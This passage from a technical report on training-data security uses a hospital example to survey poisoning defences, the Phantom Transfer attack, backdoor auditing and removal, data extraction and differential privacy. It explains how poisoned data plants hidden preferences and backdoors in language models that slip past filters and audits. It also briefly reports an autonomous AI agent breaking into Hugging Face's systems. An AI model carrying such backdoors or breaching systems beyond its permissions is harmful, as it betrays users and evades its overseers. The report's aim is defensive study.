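5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples the team expects.
6. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

Step 3 works because two separate groups create extra variation along the line between them. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average poisoned vector and the average clean one. If $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned groups, which describe how much each group varies in every direction, the covariance of the mixture is

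$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon \Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along $\Delta$ and none at right angles to it. If this exceeds the ordinary variation by enough, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

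$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the clean and poisoned averages must be at least $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11, apart. At a distance of 11, the poison raises the variance from 1 to about 6.7. The average of all the examples lies 0.55 from the clean average and 10.45 from the poisoned one, so a typical clean example scores about 1.3 and a typical poisoned one about 110.

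Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images for each. With 250 poisoned images under one label, the model gave the attacker's label to about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After they removed the high-scoring images and retrained the model, its error rate on test images with the trigger was within 1% of a clean model's. The method failed on the raw pixels, so it depends on what the model learned.

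The distance needed to guarantee success grows as the poison becomes rarer. It is about 24 times $\sigma$ when 1% of the data is poisoned, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that attacks on code models still succeeded every time at that rate. For 250 documents in 100 million, it is about 1,550 times $\sigma$. The method may sometimes work at shorter distances. Still, a good result at 5% is weak evidence of how well it would work on a pretraining corpus, which also has no labels to divide it by.

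An attacker can also keep the groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and told the method which label to check. The method flagged 135 images, but it found no poisoned images for most pairs of labels and about half of them for one pair. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a method based on each example's nearest neighbours, which detected over 99% of the poison in two other attacks whose poisoned examples had correct labels. A team that doesn't know which attack it faces would need several filters, and each would add false alarms.

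### Voting among separately trained models

None of these filters is guaranteed to work against an attacker who designs the poison to avoid it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds for any poison, up to a limited amount. The method divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on each new input's label. It assigns each record to a part by hashing the record's content, so adding or removing one record cannot move the others.

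Suppose $n_1$ models vote for the winning label and $n_2$ for the runner-up. Adding or removing one record affects one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, and the gap narrows by two. After $\rho$ such changes the gap is still at least $n_1 - n_2 - 2\rho$, so the result cannot change as long as $\rho$ is no larger than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

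where $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

Suppose the hospital divides its 50,000 records into 50 parts and trains one model on each to mark notes as urgent or routine, with ties counting as urgent. For one note, 36 models vote urgent and 14 vote routine. Adding or removing a record can switch one vote, so the result withstands 11 such changes. Altering a record can switch two, so five altered records could narrow the result to 26 to 24, and a sixth could reverse it. Even a unanimous vote would withstand only 12 altered records, far fewer than the 500 that a data engineer might change.

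Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images. The fourth column gives how many records could be added or removed with half of the test images still having a correct and guaranteed label. The last column gives the total training time for all the parts on one graphics processor.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
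| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, but each model learns from less data. For the photographs and traffic signs, this made the models so much worse that the guarantee shrank too. The ordinary CIFAR-10 models that Tran and colleagues trained were 92–93% accurate. Those models used a different design, so the comparison is rough, but about 20 percentage points is a lot of accuracy to lose in exchange for withstanding nine changes. The developer also has to run every model for each prediction.

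The defense loses much less accuracy if an attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. It would suit a hospital that holds its own records and pays a contractor only to label them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes another refinement, which copies small pieces of the data into several overlapping training sets.

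All such schemes assume that the poison is small compared with the dataset, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) identifies as the basic assumption of majority voting. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the reason: each poisoned record can affect only a limited number of votes. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the corpus. This is hardly practical for a large language model, whose free-form answers are also hard to count as votes. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect a model, offers a related guarantee but reduces accuracy.

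### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed the Phantom Transfer attack, published in February 2026, to get past every filter applied to training data. It resembles subliminal learning, but it uses ordinary instructions and answers instead of lists of numbers. The training examples seem to teach only brevity, but they also make a model favour a particular person, country or religion.

The researchers started with the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They told a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer as briefly as possible. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target. GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times for positive feeling towards the target, and the researchers dropped any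 answer with a rating above zero. The answers that were left looked innocent. For example, the pro-UK data answers a question about what an API is with "A software intermediary."

They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B, and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 Mini and the larger GPT-4.1, on this data. They then asked each of these four students for its favourite religion, president, leader or country in 50 ways. Across all 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, the students named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data from the same teachers. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the effect did not require the teacher and student to be related. For example, a preference for Reagan passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1, which named him 84% of the time. Preferences also passed to three more students, from the Gemma-4, Llama and Qwen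 families, at rates of 6% to 96%.

The attack is unpredictable. Data from GPT-4.1 almost never produced a preference for Stalin, perhaps because that model did not fully adopt the role. In a test of 30 public figures with a larger student model, Gemma-3-27B, the rate of mentions rose by at least ten percentage points for 11 figures but did not rise for Picasso or George Orwell.

Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Several defences used information that no real defender would have. One judge received a full description of the attack and the target, one word-frequency test used clean answers from the same teacher as its trusted text, and a classifier was trained on labelled poison for the same four targets. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence, averaged over the four targets, with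 Gemma as the teacher.

| Defence | Target named |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 60% |
| Word frequency | 63% |
| Word frequency, with matching clean text | 61% |
| Judge | 54% |
| Judge, with a description of the attack | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
| SPECTRE, a refined spectral method | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 57% |
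| Classifier trained on labelled poison | 32% |

The judges and word-frequency tests removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they would remove from clean data by mistake. Both found every "BadMagick" example, so they can detect some kinds of poisoning. Paraphrasing helped most among the defences that did not need labelled poison, but a third of the answers still named the target. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the preference for Reagan at 56%. It also left far fewer training examples, as few as 4,266 for the UK, so part of its effect may come from the smaller dataset.

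### What the size of the poisoned share changes

The most important limit on the result is that the whole dataset was poisoned in these tests. A filter therefore had no clean majority to compare the poison with, and the only complete defence would have been to discard all the data. According to the paper's abstract, a defender cannot filter out the poison even with exact knowledge of how it got there. That is fair for the filters tested, but a defender who knew that an untrusted party had generated the whole dataset could reject it.

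A separate experiment varied the share of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about as much effect as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the share seems to matter here, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. Adding trusted clean data can therefore weaken Phantom Transfer, if the developer has enough of it. The effect also depended on the kind of prompt. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to less open-ended prompts.

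An attacker who controls a few of the hospital's 50,000 records would probably achieve little with this method, but a contractor who writes most of a fine-tuning set could achieve a lot. The researchers did not test other kinds of training, datasets with long answers, or whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They also lacked the resources to repeat each condition several times.

Nobody yet knows which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between styles of wording and the targets during pretraining, which would explain why the effect passes between unrelated models and survives paraphrasing. When they generated data by adding a steering vector to the teacher instead of instructing it, the data contained open praise of the target but affected the students less, which they call confusing.

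### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues also checked whether an auditor could detect the attack after training. They used three methods on models with a preference for Reagan:

- *Petri*, an automated system in which one model interrogates another, rated the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention. An unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4, so the ratings were of little use.
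- *Direct questions*, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", worked better. GPT-5 read the answers and concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of all four poisoned models, compared with 30% for the unpoisoned one. It identified the problem as a steered preference in between 0% and 60% of evaluations, depending on the model.
- *Prefilling* makes the model complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to". It raised suspicion in 60% of evaluations for Gemma-3 and 100% for OLMo-2, but also in 40% for the unpoisoned model. It was not available for the two OpenAI models.

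The researchers then used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples to build a version with a backdoor, in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. An auditor who didn't mention him would therefore have little to find. Paraphrasing and the judge with a description of the attack also failed to stop this version. Direct questions now raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model, and they never led GPT-5 to identify a backdoor.

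A drop in benchmark scores is another possible warning sign. In the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on poisoned data written by Gemma, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's clean data. A drop that large should worry a developer who knows what score to expect, but a developer who has only the poisoned dataset can't make this comparison. The drop was also much smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the data.

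Banerjee and Aarne think that tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and that auditors with access to the weights and activations have a better chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defences used after training generally require that access and a small set of clean data. A hospital that rents a model over the internet has to rely on its supplier for such an audit.

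### Tracing the damage

Once a team finds poison or a planted behaviour, it should first stop using the affected model for anything dangerous. It should then use the provenance records to find the other models trained on the same data. The search has to include any data those models generated, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each generated example. Logs of every transformation can also show whether a cleaning step introduced the poison.

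Sometimes the team has only a bad answer, such as a doubled dose, and has to work backwards to the data. Measuring each record's influence directly, by retraining without it, would take the hospital 50,000 training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. With $N$ training records, the influence of record $z$ on a measurement $m$ is approximately

$$\text{Inf}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

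Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the slope of the loss on record $z$ and shows which way that record pushed the weights. $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, and $\nabla m$ shows how the measurement changes when the weights change. In the one-number model that estimates an average, the formula gives $(z - \theta)/N$. For a record with the value 10 among 1,000 that average about 0, this is about 0.01, which is how much the record actually raised the estimate.

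For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute, so practical methods use further approximations. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses as little as one affected example to trace a bad behaviour to the poisoned training data, then retrains the model without that data. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of search more tractable than general filtering, because defenders can start from a short list of catastrophic behaviours. But the search requires an example of the bad behaviour, so it can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

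### Choosing a repair

The team can train the model further, make it *unlearn* the poison by adjusting its weights, roll back to a version saved before the poison entered, or retrain without the poison.

| Repair | What the team needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Clean examples, ideally aimed at the planted behaviour | The backdoor may survive unnoticed |
| Unlearning | The poisoned records, or some of them | Often incomplete, and can reduce accuracy |
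| Rollback | A trustworthy saved model and the date the poison entered | Loses everything learned since |
| Retraining | All the poisoned records, or a clean source | Expensive, and fails if poison remains |

Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that when a model is retrained, any poison the team has missed will plant the backdoor again. If an attacker altered 500 of the hospital's records and the team found 400, the remaining 100 would still be more than the 50 to 90 that were enough in the GPT-3.5 experiments by Souly and colleagues. Discarding everything from the suspect source is therefore safer than deleting only the records that look bad.

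Unlearning takes less computation than retraining, but it has had mixed results against poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tried several methods on an image model after swapping some labels, such as "cat" and "truck", and none completely removed the effect. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack, even though it assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poison. One method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not when removing 5,000.

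Schoepf and Foster developed a method for the more realistic case in which the team has found only some of the poisoned data. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Attackers can also target the removal process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit specially chosen data and then request its deletion, making some unlearning methods much slower.

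### Whether backdoors survive further training

In the best-known study of whether further training removes planted behaviours, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some persisted through fine-tuning, training with rewards, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

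Later work suggests that training aimed at backdoors works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to take harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting files, in response to a trigger. Triggers included the name of a town, a range of network addresses and a formal writing style. They then tested a defense for someone who knows neither the trigger nor the action. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

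Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the action the defender had planted. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names, the original never survived intact. After the defender also removed the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Planting the second backdoor was less effective on models with several original backdoors, but the complete procedure still suppressed the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

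One treated model no longer acted on the original trigger, but its activations still contained traces of it. The treatment had apparently broken the link between the trigger and the action without completely erasing the trigger. Whether later training could restore that link matters to anyone who plans to keep using such a model.

These results don't contradict those of 2024, because the earlier safety training did not include this procedure. They come from a single model with eight billion parameters and backdoors planted in fine-tuning. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived several later stages of clean training, and Huang and colleagues cite work on backdoors designed to persist. The procedure is a reasonable precaution for a model that is too expensive to replace, but a team that has used it cannot assume the model is clean.

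The hospital has an easier choice because it fine-tuned an existing model. It can return to that model, discard all 2,000 of the contractor's drafts and fine-tune again, which takes very little compute compared with pretraining. This will not help if the original model came with a backdoor, because only the supplier can retrain that model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring the outputs of a model that may still be compromised, limiting it to narrow tasks and isolating it from other systems. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes STRIP, a run-time check for image models that disturbs an input and looks for a prediction that stays unusually stable, because a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture. The hospital could use a simpler check, in which ordinary software compares every dose in a draft summary with the patient's prescription. This would catch a doubled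 dose whether it came from poisoned data or an accidental error.

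## Keeping confidential training records from getting out

Confidential training records can get out in three ways: someone copies the files, the model repeats records it has memorised, or someone works out from the model's behaviour that a known person's record was in the training set. A model that summarises patient records might, for example, put one patient's phone number in another patient's summary, and a check on doses would not catch it. Access controls and encryption protect the files but do much less to prevent leaks through the model, which people outside the training team are meant to use.

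### Stolen files

Mercor hires experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from companies that used the library (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information.

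It is less clear whether the intruder also took customers' datasets. Nolan called reports of this unconfirmed, though the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Dataset hosts are targets too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved.

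A thief with a valid password gets past most access controls, so keeping less data within reach limits what can be stolen. The hospital's contractor needs only the drafts it is correcting, not all 50,000 patient records, and it should delete those drafts after delivering them.

### What makes a model memorise a record

A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights encode the passage closely enough that the model gives that passage a very high probability. To test for extraction, researchers commonly give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

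Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, ran tests closer to what a stranger might try. They used seven open models whose training data included the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from a failed energy company. In one test, they prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. Its answers contained an average of 374 different real addresses from the training data over three runs.

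They counted only addresses they could find in that data. This check matters because a smaller model, given prompts such as a request to send an email to someone, wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like addresses, and only 27 were real. Even a real address may be a guess, since many Enron addresses follow the same pattern of first and last name.

Addresses repeated many times in the training data were much easier to recover. Across all the tests, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, compared with 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. The number of real addresses per run also increased with model size, from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion in a family of models that differed only in size.

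Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers at different rates of repetition. This ruled out other reasons why addresses that occur often might be easier to extract. An attacker who knew the text just before each value recovered none of the values when each occurred once, 36% at five occurrences and 90% at ten.

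They also compared four models at the same rates of repetition. At ten occurrences, they extracted 64.4% of the values from Llama-3.2-1B but almost none from Gemma-3-1B, which is about the same size. A hospital therefore has to test the model it uses, because it can't look up a safe number of repetitions.

Strings that follow no pattern are another risk. If the numbers in a dataset follow a rule, a model can learn it, but if they are arbitrary, the model can reduce the loss only by memorising each number together with its owner's name. *TRAP* (2026) found more memorisation in such cases, and found that memorisation kept rising long after the model had stopped improving on new data. A patient's hospital number is especially likely to be memorised because it is arbitrary and repeated in every note about that patient.

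*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeated phone numbers much less often than email addresses, but Makhlouf and colleagues recovered both at about the same rate when they occurred often.

### Working out whose records were used

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess at it. If the model was fine-tuned on an HIV clinic's patient records, learning that someone's record was included could reveal their diagnosis. The simplest method compares the model's loss on the suspected record with its loss on similar records that were not in the training data, since loss tends to be lower on records used in training.

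Researchers often report the chance that such a test ranks a random training record above a random unused one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the main comparison by Noor and colleagues, the figure for ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 51% to 74%, depending on the model. In a broader test with other training settings, it exceeded 96% for several models.

The same test did poorly at predicting which values an attacker could extract, scoring 54%. A developer therefore has to try extracting records to learn whether they can get out. Even if extraction fails, an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

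### Planted records that expose other people's

Poisoning can also make a model reveal records that the attacker has never seen. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) studies an attacker who knows the format of a confidential record and the surrounding words, such as a person's name, but not the secret itself. The attacker plants training records that lower the probability the model gives to similar but wrong values, so that the real value stands out when the model learns it. After that, the attacker only queries the model.

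The researchers put 100 invented secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, into the training data of nine language models. They tested three levels of attacker access. In one, the attacker takes part in *federated learning*, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The table shows the share of secrets to which the models gave a probability above 50%, so an attacker would usually get each one within two tries.

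| What the attacker controls | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Some of the training data | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| One of ten participants in federated learning | 0–7% | 83–100% |

The middle row matters most to the hospital because it covers the kind of access a contractor has. The paper's introduction gives the highest rate for this version as 86%, which doesn't match the paper's results. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack. The attack also worked on models that read images of medical forms.

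Several conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers planted about 100 records for each secret and trained for 20 passes over the data, while Noor and colleagues used three passes. The version of the attack that needs only data also assumed the attacker had a similar model to practise on. It relies on unusual strings in the planted records. A filter might catch these strings, but apart from differential privacy, Al Mamun and colleagues tested only defences for federated learning. Two of those four defences stopped the attack, one of them without rejecting honest participants.

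Still, 100 records are only 5% of the 2,000 drafts the hospital's contractor delivers. Keeping contractors away from confidential records does not fully protect those records if the contractors can write to the same training set.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* puts a number, $\varepsilon$, on the most that any one record can affect the trained model. Let $A$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

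$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The probability that an observer sees any given result in the model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high with a patient's record in the training data as without it, plus a very small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient was in the training set. If we ignore $\delta$, studying the model can raise that to at most 50.25% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 73% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5$ is therefore weak.

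The usual way to train such a model is *DP-SGD*, which changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Compute the adjustment to the weights that each record in the batch calls for.
2. Shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size. This is called *clipping*.
3. Add up the adjustments, then add random noise in proportion to that fixed size.
4. Keep a running total of the privacy lost over all steps, which gives the final $\varepsilon$.

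With $\varepsilon = 5$, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts, even those that occurred 50 times, and membership inference did no better than guessing. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in two models, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the share of planted values recovered at 50 occurrences from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The protection greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%.

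| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Differentially private, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These models are small. Both kinds of training also used the same learning rate and number of passes, so a developer who tuned the private version separately might lose less.

Al Mamun and colleagues also present an attack intended to get around differential privacy. The attacker ranks candidate values for the secret by how sharply the model's loss rises around each one, rather than asking the model for it. The secret ranked first only when the noise was so weak that $\varepsilon$ was infinite, which means the model had no privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the secret scored below the average wrong candidate, so the results do not show that the attack breaks the guarantee.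 But that model was also close to useless, so the paper does support a narrower warning that adding a token amount of noise to preserve accuracy may provide no protection.

Poisoning cannot weaken the guarantee for a single record, because the formula holds for every pair of datasets that differ only in that record, even if an attacker wrote all the other records.

### Several records at once

The guarantee does weaken if a secret occurs in several records. Suppose $D_0$ and $D_k$ differ in $k$ records. Change them one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$,

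$$\Pr[A(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_k) \in S].$$

For a value in 50 records with $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is $e^{250}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The good result measured at 50 occurrences is therefore not guaranteed. The hospital could restore the guarantee for each patient by treating all of a patient's notes as one record when it clips, but this would probably reduce accuracy further.

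The same bound applies to poison, since an attacker's records can only affect the model so much. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 250 poisoned records, the factor is

$$e^{250 \times 0.01} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.$$

If a bad behaviour had a 9% chance of appearing without the poison, the bound would allow it to become certain, so the guarantee offers little protection against that many records. The bound is still useful for a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance, which could rise only to about twelve in a million. But training with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes far more noise than the $\varepsilon = 5$ that already did so much damage in the table. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor for 250 records is $e^{1250}$, so differential privacy as developers normally use it gives no useful guarantee against a backdoor of that size.

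### Cheaper protections

Deduplication takes little effort and reduces the repetition that makes extraction easier. In the Enron tests, 83% of the recovered addresses were among the fifth that occurred most often. But removing duplicate documents does not help with a phone number that occurs in 30 different notes, so the hospital would have to check for repeated identifiers as well as repeated documents. Deduplication also does not guarantee that a record that occurs only once is safe from extraction.

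*Masking* replaces real details with invented ones. NSA recommends it where possible, with realistic replacements that keep the overall pattern of the data. A model cannot repeat a phone number that was never in its training data. But masking software may miss some identifiers, and an unusual medical history can identify a patient even without a name. Masking also removes information, which matters more for some tasks than others. A model that drafts discharge summaries receives the patient's real name when someone uses it, so training on invented names should do little harm to its performance.

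An *output filter* checks the model's answers before users see them. It is easy to add to an existing model, but it can miss a secret that the model spells out or translates, and it offers no protection once someone has a copy of the weights. A filter that blocked every phone number would ruin many discharge summaries. The hospital could block only identifiers that do not appear in the current patient's record, which would catch the phone number from the start of this section with few false alarms.

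For this hospital, masking and counting repeated identifiers before training, then filtering the drafts, is probably a better first choice than differential privacy. The case for differential privacy would be much stronger if the hospital planned to publish the model's weights, because outsiders could then test the model as often as they liked without the filter.

### Checking data that outsiders cannot see

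Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the data for poison. A verifier would normally read the records, but a hospital cannot hand over its patients' notes. A masked copy is a poor substitute if the model trained on the originals. For example, if a backdoor's trigger were a person's name, masking would remove it from the verifier's copy.

Commercial secrecy causes the same difficulty. Developers have not disclosed exactly what their models trained on, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) relied on guesses about which books to test, mostly choosing ones that another model had memorised. It extracted some whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, but this kind of method cannot find leaks of text that nobody thought to test for. Research on real personal data has even less material to work with. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the Enron emails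 are the only public collection that is both rich in such data and known to be in a model's training set.

An auditor can check a hospital's training data without the hospital releasing patient records. The auditor can work inside the hospital under a duty of confidentiality, or the hospital can run a screening program that both sides have agreed on and release only the totals. Cryptographic proofs can establish some facts about the data without revealing it. To test whether a model has memorised records, the auditor can supply invented patient records before training, have the hospital include each one a set number of times, and later try to extract them from the model. The auditor never sees a real patient's data in this test, but has to trust that the hospital treated the invented records like the others.

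Nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ by inspecting a finished model, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Even if some attacks on the model fail, others might still succeed. To verify a supplier's claim that $\varepsilon = 5$, a buyer needs the training program, its clipping and noise settings, and evidence that the supplier ran that program on the confidential data.

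## Keeping test data out of training and out of the model's reach

Outsiders find a test score as hard to check as a privacy guarantee, because the finished model does not show which examples the supplier kept out of training. Whether the test cases were new to the model depends on how the supplier split the data, who saw the test cases, and what the model could access during the test.

### Splitting the data

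Suppose the hospital wants a second model, one that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It could split its data like this:

1. Decide what "new" has to mean in use. If doctors will use the model on patients it has never seen, the test needs such patients. If another hospital will use it, the test needs that hospital's scans. If the model predicts future events, the test data must come from after the training period.
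2. Divide the data by that unit. Whole patients, sites or periods go to training or to the test, never single scans.
3. Remove near-duplicates that fall on both sides. Hashes find only exact copies, so the team also has to compare content, for example by looking for almost identical images. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) adds that altered copies, which developers often make to enlarge a training set, must stay on the same side as the original.
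4. Fit every preprocessing step on the training data alone. If the team scales measurements by their average, it computes that average from the training patients and applies it unchanged to the test patients. The same goes for filling in missing values and choosing which measurements to use.
5. Limit how often test results guide choices. The team compares versions of the model on a third part of the data, the *validation set*, and keeps the test for the end.

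Step 5 matters even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose the team has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are unrelated. On a test with $n$ cases, chance spreads the measured scores around 80% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$. The best of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. With 100 cases, that is

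$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.075,$$

so the team would report about 87.5%. With 1,000 cases it would report about 82.4%. Real versions of one model share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

### Several images of one patient

A brain scan is a stack of images, called slices, and the slices of one head look alike. Suppose each patient contributes three slices, and the hospital randomly assigns each slice to the training set with an 80% chance or the test set with a 20% chance. For any test slice, the chance that the patient's other two slices are also in the test set is $0.2^2 = 4\%$. The other 96% of test slices show a patient whose diagnosis the model has already learned from another slice.

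Suppose the model diagnoses strangers correctly 66% of the time, but recognises 90% of the slices from patients it has seen and repeats their diagnosis. Its accuracy on this test is

$$0.96 \times (0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.66) + 0.04 \times 0.66 \approx 0.95.$$

If the hospital splits by patient, the same model scores 66%, which is what doctors would get on new patients.

Those figures are invented, but real ones are similar. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took several sets of scans, half from patients and half from healthy people, split each set both ways, and trained three image models on them. The ranges cover the three models.

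| Scans | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| 200 people with random diagnoses | 49–53% | 94–96% |

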